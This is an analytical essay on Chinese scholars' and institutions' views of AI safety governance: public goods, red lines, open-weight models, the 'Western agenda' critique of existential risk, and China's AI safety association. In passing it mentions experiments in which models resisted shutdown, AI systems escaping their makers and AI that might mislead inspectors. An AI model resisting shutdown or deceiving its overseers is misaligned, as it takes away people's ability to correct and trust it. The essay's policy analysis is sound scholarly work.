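Chinese governance scholars mostly write about loss of control as if it were an assurance problem, but their remedies are mixed. Yao Xu and colleagues say that the main obstacle to cooperation between states on AI is the "security dilemma" (安全困境), in which each state arms out of fear and the other mistakes its precautions for aggression. They propose regular talks in which governments explain their concerns and limits to reduce misjudgement. Such talks would do little to stop free-riding, because a free-rider already understands the situation. They also recommend "reciprocal negative constraints" (互惠的负向约束), under which each party refrains from something as long as the other does, and this also fits the second table.

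These scholars reason differently about red lines. They count the "systemic loss of control" of highly autonomous systems among the risks that nobody should tolerate, along with mistakes by autonomous weapons and AI attacks on power grids, satellites and banks. They argue that states should draw the lines together, then deter violations by tracing them and assigning clear responsibility. But deterrence is needed only when a state would gain by crossing a line. A state may gain from attacking a power grid, but it is much less likely to gain from a system that escapes its own makers. Treating the two alike makes agreement on loss of control look harder than it may be.

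Free-riding is easier to see in their account of ordinary regulation. A company can train its model in a country with lax rules and process its users' data in another with weak privacy law. States competing for this business may then loosen their rules in a race to the bottom. The 2023 Hong Kong business-school column applied the same reasoning to companies, describing the market as a prisoner's dilemma. Zhao goes further, assuming that no state can rely on another's restraint without a common authority, and concludes that a world order is the only solution.

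Two governments that both want to hold back must still agree on when to do so. Yao Xu and colleagues call this difficulty 等待错失, roughly "waiting and missing the moment". There is no accepted test for AGI, and the heads of the leading companies have given dates from two to eight years away, so a government may act too late or too early. This uncertainty also worsens the assurance problem, because a country that sees its rival carrying on cannot tell whether the rival has broken its word or thinks the time has not come. Shared tests would give both governments the same basis for judging when to hold back.

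### Shared testing and early warning

According to Concordia AI, Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and Fu Ying's CISS were among the hosts of a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups. Participants could use what they heard but not say who had said it, so the workshop is evidence of what interests the two institutions but tells us little about what Xue or Fu proposed. The main evidence that Xue endorses the public-goods idea is the Chinese paper whose drafting he led, and for Fu it is the Venice statement.

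Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report with a fuller plan, written with about 40 contributors from China and abroad and released by an expert programme of the World Internet Conference in November 2025. They warned of risks to strategic stability, international security "and even human survival" (quoted in *AI Safety in China #24*), including loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. They noted that only a few countries take part in cross-border testing of frontier models, and proposed a wider system centred on the UN with three tasks. The first is to reach agreement on uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival, including joint limits on the use of AI in work on missiles and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second is to provide cross-border early warning, using shared tools and testing platforms. The third is to set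 up an emergency protocol under which states would suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models once a catastrophic danger was identified.

The proposal describes what the emergency response would do, which goes beyond what is known of the Action Plan's emergency measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China organises the conference, so its officials are likely to have seen the proposal, but they did not promote it much. The official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and do not mention AI safety.

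Yao Xu and colleagues want scientists to develop tests, risk frameworks and accident-reporting systems as public goods. They argue that common tools narrow disagreement about how large a risk is, give regulators something to apply, and are less politically sensitive than a treaty. They call work on common formats and testing tools 接口型合作 ("interface-type cooperation") and hope that small agreements like these will lead to larger ones. The first table fits this work fairly well. One country's test helps every other country, so each may wait for another to pay for it. But the sums are small for a large state, which may pay for all of it because its own benefit exceeds the cost.

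Early warning is harder. A government that learns of a new way to break into foreign networks may prefer to keep it for its own spies. A company that reports an escaped model risks punishment. A warning system would need to reward early reporting, and none of these proposals explains how.

### Help for developing countries and the UN's role

In 2024, Yao Xu called for closing the governance gap with developing countries. In the 2026 report, he and his colleagues propose training in safety assessment, quick sharing of threat information, and tools made for local needs, such as detecting false content in elections. They also mention a planned China–ASEAN network for safety assessments, warnings about model risks, and joint emergency response.

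Arithmetic supports helping the weakest. If ten developers work independently, and nine have a 99% chance of keeping control of their systems this year while the tenth has an 80% chance, the chance that none loses control is about 73%. Making the nine perfect would raise it only to 80%, while bringing the tenth up to 99% would raise it to about 90%. However, most developing countries train no dangerous systems, and the likelier dangers for them are fraud, cyberattacks and other people's mistakes.

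Xiao Xi, dean of the school of international and public affairs at Jilin University, makes a similar case about biological risks. She warns that models with their safeguards removed can help terrorists reconstruct dangerous organisms, and notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification mechanism. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, she also complains that developing countries struggle to obtain the data they need for safety, and calls for stronger cooperation centred on the UN.

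Scholars prefer the UN because every state belongs to it. Yao Xu and colleagues write that rules rich countries made among themselves suit poorer ones badly and lack legitimacy. They acknowledge that the UN is short of money, slow and has a weak hold over the great powers, and they recommend using it as a platform alongside smaller groups such as BRICS. They also note that states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014 without any binding result, because decisions need consensus and a few governments can block them. A plan to halt dangerous AI through the same procedures could be blocked in the same way.

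Mutual restraint on frontier training may not require every state's consent. Only a few countries can train the most capable models, so an agreement among them would cover most of the danger for now. Other countries could join later and would have a strong interest in making sure the first signatories complied. This would be less inclusive than the scholars want, and it is the arrangement that Zeng's group criticised in testing, where a few countries decide and everyone else bears the risk.

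### Diplomacy and the missing stop rule

One complaint is that the language of shared futures mainly serves China's diplomacy, and Yao Xu and colleagues supply some evidence for it. They call AI safety an important field in which great powers can present a responsible image. They also advise China to put development at the centre of AI governance and to keep 安全化, the treatment of everything as a security matter, from taking over the agenda. Concordia AI's account of the ministerial meeting at the 2025 conference, which more than 30 countries and international organisations attended, shows a similar balance, with most of the emphasis on the gap between rich and poor. Dong Ting thinks that states now compete over how to define AI risk. If so, the public-goods account is one of several competing definitions.

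Defenders can say that a useful proposal remains useful even if it flatters the proposer, and that American governments have also gained prestige from public goods. A better test is whether a government accepts a sacrifice. Sponsoring a resolution requires almost none, and offering training abroad requires a small one and wins friends. Letting foreign inspectors see a Chinese data centre, or halting a Chinese laboratory's best model, would be a large sacrifice. China has made no public offer of that kind, so the diplomatic reading explains the official record well. It is much weaker at explaining why Zeng asked for emergency halts, a request that no official summary repeated.

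The lack of a rule on who must stop what is a more serious fault. Public-goods theory encourages this omission because it is about who funds a benefit. In the first table a country contributes money, and more is always welcome, whereas in the second it has to give something up at a particular time and in a way the other side can see. "Humanity shares one future" gives China and the United States a reason to act but does not specify what either must do. Even the emergency protocol from Zeng's group needs somebody to declare that the danger is catastrophic. The UN's scientific panel produces assessments but cannot order anyone to stop. The Security Council can, but China and the United States, the two countries most likely to need stopping, both have a veto there.

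Yao Xu and colleagues think a single strict world framework is out of reach in the near term, so they want governments to begin with narrow pilots and then build a "core circle" of rules that others can join. This is sensible for cross-border harms such as cyberattacks and misuse, which they would make the first subjects of reciprocal limits. It suits loss of control only if there is time to learn from the pilots. National law could fill part of the gap. Zhou Hui proposes giving the State Council the power to suspend training. If it had that power and Washington had an equivalent, an international agreement would only have to set out when both would use it and how each would check on the other.

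### Open models as a contribution

Chinese officials and scholars point to open models as the contribution China is already making. Yao Xu and colleagues report that Alibaba had released more than 400 Qwen models by February 2026, with over a billion downloads worldwide. A Ugandan team built a model on Qwen 3 that covers 31 of the country's languages, and Singapore's national programme used Qwen 3 for the languages of Southeast Asia. Open models matter for these languages because commercial models often charge by the token, a fragment of text, and split words in less common languages into many more tokens than English words. A company working in Swahili or Thai can therefore pay several times as much as one working in English for the same content.

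Chinese companies also benefit from open-source AI. Yao Xu and colleagues describe the open-source ecosystem as the core advantage of Chinese firms going abroad. This doesn't make the models less valuable to others, but it makes download counts poor evidence of concern for humanity.

Openness also carries a safety risk. In the arithmetic above, the chance of a disaster depends on how many people run dangerous systems and how careful they are. Publishing the weights of such a system adds an unknown number of operators, including any who want to do harm. In another part of the same report, Yao Xu and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in its first month of closed testing. They warn that if the technology became public or fell into the wrong hands, the flaws would be enough to paralyse critical infrastructure very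 quickly. They do not say whether China should publish a model of its own with the same ability.

The evidence on current open models is mixed and quickly becomes outdated. In late 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. Around the same time, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions tested seven leading models against more realistic networks. None got past real defences such as web firewalls, and the researchers concluded that the models were not yet a significant threat. The two results are more consistent than they seem, because writing attack code is easier than using it against a defended target. But the second study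 predates Mythos, and Chinese developers are not far behind American ones. Yao Xu and colleagues cite Stanford's estimate that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%.

Supporters of open models reply that relying on closed ones is dangerous too. If a few American companies own all the capable systems, other countries will depend on technology they cannot examine or adapt, and the companies can cut anyone off. Researchers in poorer countries also need models whose inner workings they can study to test for deception or build defences. This is a strong case for publishing most models, but a weak one for publishing a model that could help a novice disable a hospital network, because the harm from a single bad user may exceed the benefit to thousands of good ones.

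The Action Plan's safety guidelines for open-source communities would help if they applied before publication. A developer would first test a model for dangerous abilities and release the weights if it passed. Otherwise, the developer would offer the model only through its own servers, where it can still refuse requests or close accounts. This rule fits the public-goods argument better than unlimited openness, because people everywhere share the harm from a published weapon design just as they share the benefit from a published vaccine design. Chinese companies might sometimes have to keep their best models closed and lose some of the sales abroad that openness now brings them.

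## The argument that existential risk is a Western agenda

A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would restrict Alibaba and DeepSeek more than OpenAI, which already withholds the weights of its best models. This difference may lead people to question whether the warnings behind such rules are really about safety. Several Chinese scholars raised that question in print between 2023 and 2025, and their answers differ more than the phrase "Western agenda" suggests.

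### Dong Ting on who defines the danger

Dong begins the September 2025 *China Daily* article with a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Hinton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Scientists and officials from several countries nodded gravely, but their countries went back to competing. Dong asks why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential.

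Dong argues that states and companies also compete to define the risk. Physicists can measure a bomb's blast and climate scientists have agreed on indicators, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligent machines or something no one has thought of. Each party can therefore promote the danger that suits it. Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, which puts Silicon Valley at the centre and makes its companies "both sources of danger and essential partners in control". Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness, where they can build on their experience with data protection. In Dong's account, China's claim that AI safety is a global public good challenges Western dominance and supports the case for a multipolar order.

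Companies and professions also describe AI risk in terms of their own specialities. OpenAI talks about aligning AI with human goals, and Anthropic about "constitutional AI", a way of training models on written principles. Computer scientists warn of technical catastrophe and economists of lost jobs. Dong concludes that people now construct the story of a risk first and then deduce the technical threat from it, reversing the usual order. Whoever gets a definition accepted as science gains influence over markets, technology and even the world order.

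Dong attributes a self-serving narrative to Beijing as well as to the West. Dong still wants governments to cooperate, and argues that negotiators should pursue their own agendas while understanding other people's legitimate interests, and that the public should learn to ask who gains from a warning. Dong considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary, and thinks governments should accept that they see the risks differently and let several models of governance compete in practice.

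The assurance problem offers another explanation of the puzzle. Disagreement about what the danger is may make cooperation harder, but cooperation often fails even without it, since two governments can both fear a danger and still race. Dong's own comparisons support this. Washington and Moscow both knew what nuclear weapons could do, yet they built tens of thousands of them, and countries still burn coal despite agreement among climate scientists.

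The reversed order describes companies' choice of safety benchmarks quite well, but it doesn't fit the history of the worry about losing control, which was raised by people who had no chatbot to sell. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics whom Dong quoted in *Fears over AI dangers are hindering the chance to create a better future* (2023), warned decades ago that machines might pursue goals their makers did not really want. Singer and colleagues trace the concern among Chinese scientists to the late 2010s, and Zhao Tingyang wrote about superintelligence in 2018.

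Competition between models of governance suits some risks better than others. If one country requires labels on synthetic video and another makes platforms delete it, officials can compare the results after a few years and copy the better rule. But if a system escapes control in one country's experiment, the effects might spread to others. Qi sorts risks by severity and identifiability, which yields four types of relations between countries on AI, from joint development to cautious isolation. This approach would let governments tolerate disagreement about commercial chatbots but insist on common rules for systems that might copy themselves.

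### Su and Jia on borrowed fear

Su and Jia, who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, give a more detailed account of how fear of AI becomes policy. Some people sincerely believe that a current situation is like a past one and apply the old lesson, while others already want a policy and pick a historical comparison that supports it. Su and Jia think both happen when people compare AI with nuclear weapons. Their example of the second is American hawks who promote a Cold War analogy to mobilise opinion at home for a hard line on China.

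Su and Jia cite research showing that experts' messages, rather than real disasters, made the public afraid of AI. Once people picture AI as a bomb, it seems natural to restrict who may have it. Su and Jia think such restrictions would hold back open models, widen the "intelligence divide" between countries and slow innovation. They ask experts to separate short-term from long-term risks, so that talk of superintelligence and doomsday does not crowd out more immediate problems.

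Their account of uncertainty, though, conflicts with their claim that the public's fears are exaggerated. They write that nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not exactly where it lies, whereas with AI neither regulators nor anyone else can foresee the kind of danger or where it will appear. They call this "common ignorance" (共同无知). If this ignorance is as deep as they say, nobody can know that the public's fears are exaggerated.

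Su and Jia also recommend analogies that do not cause panic, such as electricity, the internet, food safety and the sweetener aspartame. Choosing a comparison because it calms people is a strategic use of history, as is the hawks' choice of comparisons. Su and Jia would answer that theirs are also more accurate. They are right about how the technology spreads, because copying a file is easier than enriching uranium. But their analogies leave out what worries people about loss of control, which is that an AI system, unlike aspartame, might mislead an inspector.

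These scholars and others argue that the existential-risk framing may protect leading companies, justify export controls, draw attention from inequality, or sell products. These accusations often appear together, but each needs its own evidence and would show something different if true.

### Protection for the leading companies

Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) made a version of the first accusation in a debate about weapons. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua CISS report, they complained that developed countries in America and Europe treated writing "soft rules" (软规则) on military AI as a way to build their own advantage. Others were still arguing over whether to ban autonomous weapons.

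In *“系统—生活世界”视域下大模型时代的全球秩序*, Ye Wenjie and Gao Qiqi (2025) argue that closed models such as GPT strengthen an American-centred hegemony, because only a few companies have the data and computing power to train them and the models spread one culture's knowledge to everyone else. Ye and Gao see DeepSeek's open models as a way for other countries to help shape the global order. They criticise closed technology rather than warnings of extinction, but a ban on open weights would strengthen the monopoly they describe.

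Safety rules can have this effect even if the people who write them don't intend it. Suppose testing a model costs 50 million yuan regardless of the developer's size. A company with revenue of 50 billion yuan would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while a start-up with revenue of 200 million yuan would spend 25%. Regulators could avoid much of this disparity by testing only the most capable models or by paying for the tests themselves.

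It is harder to show that the leading companies are behind the warnings. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, proposed the restrictions on open models that Su and Jia criticise. Marc Andreessen, a prominent Silicon Valley investor, wrote against AI safety regulation. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and colleagues, has a Google vice president among its co-authors. The rules that Gao, Xue Lan and their co-authors proposed in *Science* would have applied first to the companies with the most capable models, requiring them to prove their systems safe and possibly to stop training them.

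If the accusation is true, the rules need different authors or a different design, but the models are no safer. Similarly, a large drug company may welcome expensive clinical trials because small rivals can't afford them, but untested drugs are still dangerous.

The same scholar can hold both views. Gao signed the Shanghai statement on deceptive AI systems in July 2025, the same year he and Ye described GPT as an instrument of hegemony.

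### Export controls and exclusion

Su and Jia's main evidence for the second accusation is the American government's January 2025 export-control framework. As they describe it, the framework cut China, Russia, North Korea and some other countries off from advanced AI chips, model weights and cloud computing. They see it as Cold War arms control applied to a technology that spreads too easily to be controlled that way, and they cite DeepSeek as proof that a blockade only encourages its target to develop substitutes.

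The timing does not support the idea that extinction warnings produced the controls. Washington began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, five months before the pause letter, and justified this mainly by China's military modernisation. American advocates of a hard line have also mostly talked about winning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, founder of a company that supplies training data, told President Trump that America must win "the AI War". In his essay against safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China overtaking the United States was the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses.

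Scholars call this process securitisation, in which speakers justify exceptional measures by presenting a subject as a matter of security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied it in the United States through 25 public statements. Su and Jia are right that securitisation happens, but it can happen without any mention of extinction. It also happens in Beijing. Zeng Jinghan (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, writes that ChatGPT made China anxious about losing the AI race and about the security of its ideology and regime, and that China responded with rules on generative AI.

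If superintelligence would kill everyone whoever builds it, winning the race would be worthless, so a person who wants America to build it first must think that Americans could control it. Someone who fears extinction may still favour chip controls, because a race with fewer competitors is easier to stop. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the most vocal advocates of chip controls against China. In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei warns of the dangers of powerful AI in general and also presents the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit that published the extinction statement, wrote a strategy for superintelligence with Wang and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. A Chinese scholar who suspects that American warnings and American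 strategy overlap can point to these texts.

Chinese readers of the popular press seldom see that overlap. Duff collected 61 mainland media pieces about four such essays and found that 85% took no position on them. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, and only 18% of the pieces about Amodei's essay did. A financial news site published a nearly complete translation of that essay without the paragraph that singles out the Party. Chinese editors tend to leave out the passages that would best support the Western-agenda argument. Duff thinks the omissions probably reflect self-censorship and readers' greater interest in technology, and sees no coherent state-directed narrative. The sample consists of media coverage, so it does not measure scholars' opinions.

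If the accusation were entirely true, China would have a reason to oppose the controls but not to skip safety tests on its own models, because it can run those tests without accepting anyone's chip ban.

### Inequality and development

Many more Chinese texts deal with inequality than with extinction, and readers can easily mistake this choice of subject for a denial of extinction risk. *全球智能鸿沟的演变态势与普惠路径研究* (2026), a report on the "intelligence divide" led by Fang Xingdong, executive director of a research centre on international communication at Zhejiang University, warns of a "next great divergence" between countries. It expects this divergence to come from unequal access to computing power, data that represent some peoples badly, and rules that other countries write. Fang's group blames a combination of high technical barriers, monopoly capital and geopolitics, and recommends open, cheap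 models. Their argument does not depend on extinction being unlikely.

In *DeepSeek助力“全球南方”强化“数智主权”*, Shi Anbin and Zheng En argue that Western countries practise "data colonialism", using their control of chips and cloud platforms to keep the Global South dependent. They cite a Stanford study that found far more semantic errors in the languages of the Global South than in English, and accuse Washington of using chip controls to slow these countries' development. Like Fang's, their complaint is about exclusion.

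Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, fears a more drastic outcome. *人工智能时代的社会秩序* (2025) describes a "shepherd society" in which a few companies and authorities control AI while scattered users let it weaken their minds. AI becomes the sheepdog and destroys the present human way of life. This needs no superintelligence, and it resembles what Zhao called "de-existence", in which people survive without deciding anything. Zheng wants governments to take the lead through stronger duties for platforms, monitoring and education. Zheng should not be listed among those who think the danger is a Western invention, because this is a warning of a civilisational disaster by another route.

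The claim that talk of extinction takes attention from such problems appears in Su and Jia, but it is not specifically Chinese, since Richards and colleagues make it in North America. It is true only if attention to one risk comes at the expense of the others. This is plausible at a summit with two days of sessions. It is less plausible for research if safety makes up only 1 to 3% of AI publications, as the *Science* co-authors estimated, because ending all safety research would free very little for work on poverty.

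In China, it is hard to find evidence that discussion of extinction draws attention away from inequality. The government's initiatives give more space to development than to loss of control, and the World Internet Conference has hosted both Fang's report and the one in which Zeng Yi's group warned of danger to human survival. If discussion of extinction did crowd out inequality somewhere, the remedy would be to divide time and money more fairly. It would still be an open question whether a system can escape control, and an escape would harm poor countries as much as rich ones.

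### A sales pitch

A company that warns its product might end humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Dong comes close to accusing AI firms of promoting themselves this way, writing that the American vocabulary draws attention to Silicon Valley's advanced systems and that firms pick the safety benchmarks on which they do well. But Dong also grants that OpenAI's talk of alignment refers to real technical problems.

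If the accusation were right, people with products to sell would warn most, and people without them would have little reason to join in. Many signatories don't fit this pattern. Dong notes that Hinton has given much the same talk since leaving Google in 2023. Zeng Yi works for a state academy and Xue Lan for a university, and the pause letter asked companies to stop training the models that the warnings supposedly advertise. Reassurance can also serve commercial interests, since investors and software companies gain when customers and regulators are relaxed.

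If warnings of existential risk are a sales pitch, listeners should give little weight to what a company says about its own models and more to independent tests. This applies to Chinese companies too. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, cites recent remarks about AGI and safety by the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Zhipu, whose companies both sell models, as a sign that a consensus is forming in China.

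### Does an interest make a claim false?

Each accusation, even if true, is about who gains from a claim. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. But a speaker's motives matter when listeners depend on the speaker's word, and a calculation shows how much.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then hears a warning. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not. The percentages in this example are invented.

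| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that profits from alarm in either case | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| A company that profits, but hesitates to exaggerate | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| A scholar with nothing to sell and something to lose | 30% | 5% | 40% |

Out of 100 cases, the danger is real and the scholar warns of it in 3 (30% of 10), and the danger is not real but the scholar warns of it anyway in 4.5 (5% of 90). The scholar's warning therefore raises the estimate to 3 out of 7.5, or 40%. The warning from the company in the top row gives no information, so the estimate stays at 10%. A speaker's interest can make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning counts against the danger only if the speaker would be more likely to give it when there was nothing to fear.

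The political argument is therefore strong against people who believe in extinction risk because a chief executive told them about it, but weak against anyone who has followed the reasoning about unwanted goals or looked at experiments in which models resisted shutdown, because other researchers can check both. Dong could reply that this evidence does not yet settle the matter and that power determines what people accept in the meantime. That is a good reason to have people with different interests run the tests, but not a good reason to lower the estimate of the risk.

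The argument that a claim is false because it serves someone's interests would also count against the scholars who used it. China gains when other countries distrust American safety rules, so by the same reasoning it would be false that extinction risk is an American tool, and also that safety is a global public good. Chinese safety standards put political stability first. When Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none and praised the government's work instead, as one would expect from those standards. But the standards also cover dangers that regulators elsewhere recognise, and the censorship does not make those dangers less real.

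Dong's article states that recognizing risks as constructed does not mean denying that they are real, and that technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. In the 2023 column, Dong accepted that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, but also pointed out that the rush to make rules assumes that AI will soon overtake human intellect. In 2026 Dong contributed an essay to the CISS collection that Xiao opened, on possible Chinese–American cooperation against AI disinformation. This is consistent with the article's advice to cooperate on particular problems without first agreeing on which is greatest. Dong leaves open which safeguards every country needs and who should check them.

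### Scholars who accept both the politics and the danger

Existential risk from AI could be real even if the idea came from the West, and Chinese concern has more than one source. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, described a marked change in Chinese views of AI safety over the previous two years. Leading Western scientists had been warning of catastrophe for much longer, and their arguments probably helped bring about the change. But Weng Chunlu uses the Party's term "bottom-line thinking" in planning for a possible AI "Chernobyl", and Zhao discusses superintelligence as part of a theory about *tianxia*.

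In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, Zeng Yi's research centre responded to the charge that the warnings were meant to hold others back. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) argued that controlling safety risks keeps development steady, and that neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement aimed to impede AI. This is accurate about Zeng's own purpose, but the centre cannot speak for every signatory. The pause letter also asked developers to stop for six months, which is an impediment, even if a justified one.

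Cai Cuihong, an international-relations scholar at Fudan, accepts much of the political analysis but reaches a different conclusion. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, Cai describes the great powers as competing for control of narratives as well as technical resources and standards. Cai argues that supply chains, cross-border scientific communities and shared risks also bind these powers together and restrain conflict. A shared risk can restrain two governments only if both believe in it, so on this account a successful campaign to dismiss the danger as propaganda would weaken one of the restraints on war.

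In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao, deputy director of the centre where Dong works, worries that the habit of reading every advance in AI as one side's loss makes safety cooperation politically difficult when it is most necessary. Xiao wants more expert dialogues, a channel for reporting serious incidents and joint discussion of testing. Dong's negotiators, who look for the interest behind each definition, could take part in all of these, as long as they kept discussing a definition after finding the interest behind it.

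Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, criticizes countries that are trying to close the platforms where experts meet. Fu wrote it after the February 2025 Paris summit, having already signed two IDAIS statements. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, takes extinction more literally, arguing in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026) that misaligned systems could threaten humanity's existence and that China and the U.S. therefore share an interest in joint risk assessment, even as they compete.

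Two law scholars at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing instead criticised the United States for doing too little about AI safety, in a 2025 article for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of *Global Times*. They objected to the Trump administration's decision in January 2025 to abolish rules that had required companies to report safety-test results, and warned that without such checks, catastrophes such as loss of control over AI systems would be harder to prevent. They also condemned US technology controls as containment and expected the pressure to speed up Chinese innovation. Dong's description of an America that emphasises existential risk, published seven months later, fitted some American companies and scientists better than the government, which was deregulating AI.

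## 2025: positions after DeepSeek and the change in US policy

On 20 January 2025, the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model and Donald Trump began his second term as US president. Most Chinese scholars who feared an AI catastrophe had already said so, but the two events changed who listened to them and what China would give up by exercising restraint.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Washington's turn

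DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and anyone can download its weights. A year earlier, Chinese developers had only just overtaken GPT-3.5. R1 put a Chinese laboratory close to the frontier and shook financial markets worldwide. Singer and colleagues report that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, who wanted China to apply AI quickly and to rely on its own technology.

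Within hours of taking office, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for much of the Biden administration's AI policy. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". China and more than 60 others signed the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. In June, after the founding director of the American AI Safety Institute had resigned, the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept many of the institute's functions. In July the White House published an action plan titled *Winning the Race*.

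Washington kept up its pressure on Chinese technology companies. In March it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, on a list of organisations with which Americans may not trade. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Guancha.cn interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan, says in its editorial introduction that this pressure has only grown since Trump's first term.

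DeepSeek's R1 and the change in US policy could each make a Chinese scholar more worried about catastrophe or more reluctant to act on the worry. After R1, a dangerous system might come from a Chinese developer as easily as from an American one. But a limit on frontier training, which would have barely affected Chinese developers in 2023, would now have stopped DeepSeek. US deregulation made an accident more likely and gave China a chance to look like the responsible power, but it also made Washington less likely to match any Chinese restraint.

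In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai describe American policy as 去伦理化 ("de-ethicised"), with as little regulation as possible and a more systematic use of sanctions. They still see considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, technical standards and the spread of intelligent weapons. They suggest that the countries manage their competition in basic research, study risks together, look for ways to complement each other in civilian uses, and concentrate on crisis control in security.

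Joint study of risks could continue despite American deregulation, because two governments can share a method for testing models without agreeing on what to do with the results. But it requires laboratories that can work together, and American sanctions had just made that harder for one of China's main laboratories.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared three weeks after R1, but its founders had begun work in 2024. Britain and the United States had announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists, responding to the American researcher Max Tegmark, welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. The next month the Party leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision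 and regulation system". According to Singer and colleagues, groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that purported to represent the Chinese institute.

In September 2024, Zeng Yi, who also runs a similar institute for the city of Beijing, showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to the foreign institutes. CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, has the same meaning. The plan therefore existed before the American election and before R1.

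CnAISDA launched in Paris on 11 February 2025, at an event hosted by Xue Lan's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads. Xue introduced the association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and Yao spoke about the growth of safety research teams in China, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Vance gave his speech the same day, so the launch was not a reply to it. Yao had already expressed alarm at the World AI Conference in July 2024, when he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

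The association's eight founding institutions included Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues think the coalition let the government avoid choosing one of several rival institutions. They were surprised that the eight included the China Center for Information Industry Development, a ministry body with little record in AI policy, and suggest that it may represent industry's interests. The association had no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

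The founders presented a document in Paris asking scientists and governments to agree on red lines and on early-warning thresholds for any AI that might pose catastrophic or "existential risks" to people. The Chinese version keeps the strong term for existential risk, 生存性风险, but asks only for early warning (预警) of such systems, without thresholds. A threshold is a stricter commitment because a developer whose model has crossed it cannot easily argue that it is too early to act.

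This language went against the trend at the time. France and India had announced their own safety institutes in January without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, and the Paris summit focused mainly on development. The founders would have left extinction out if they had only wanted to please their hosts, so including it is some evidence that they meant it.

The government may have had different motives. Singer and colleagues judge that it supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. They also point out that the English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a shorter article by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers, compares CnAISDA with the Party's 2024 goal. Observers had expected a body that would supervise frontier models, but CnAISDA mainly talks to foreigners.

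### Fu Ying's defence of open models

Fu Ying became the association's main public voice. In Paris she said that China worried about both the safety of current applications and "future AI risks" arising in a period of technological explosion. In her South China Morning Post column she admitted that few people saw much promise in scientific cooperation while geopolitical tension lasted, and she asked the leading AI powers to make an exception for catastrophic risks.

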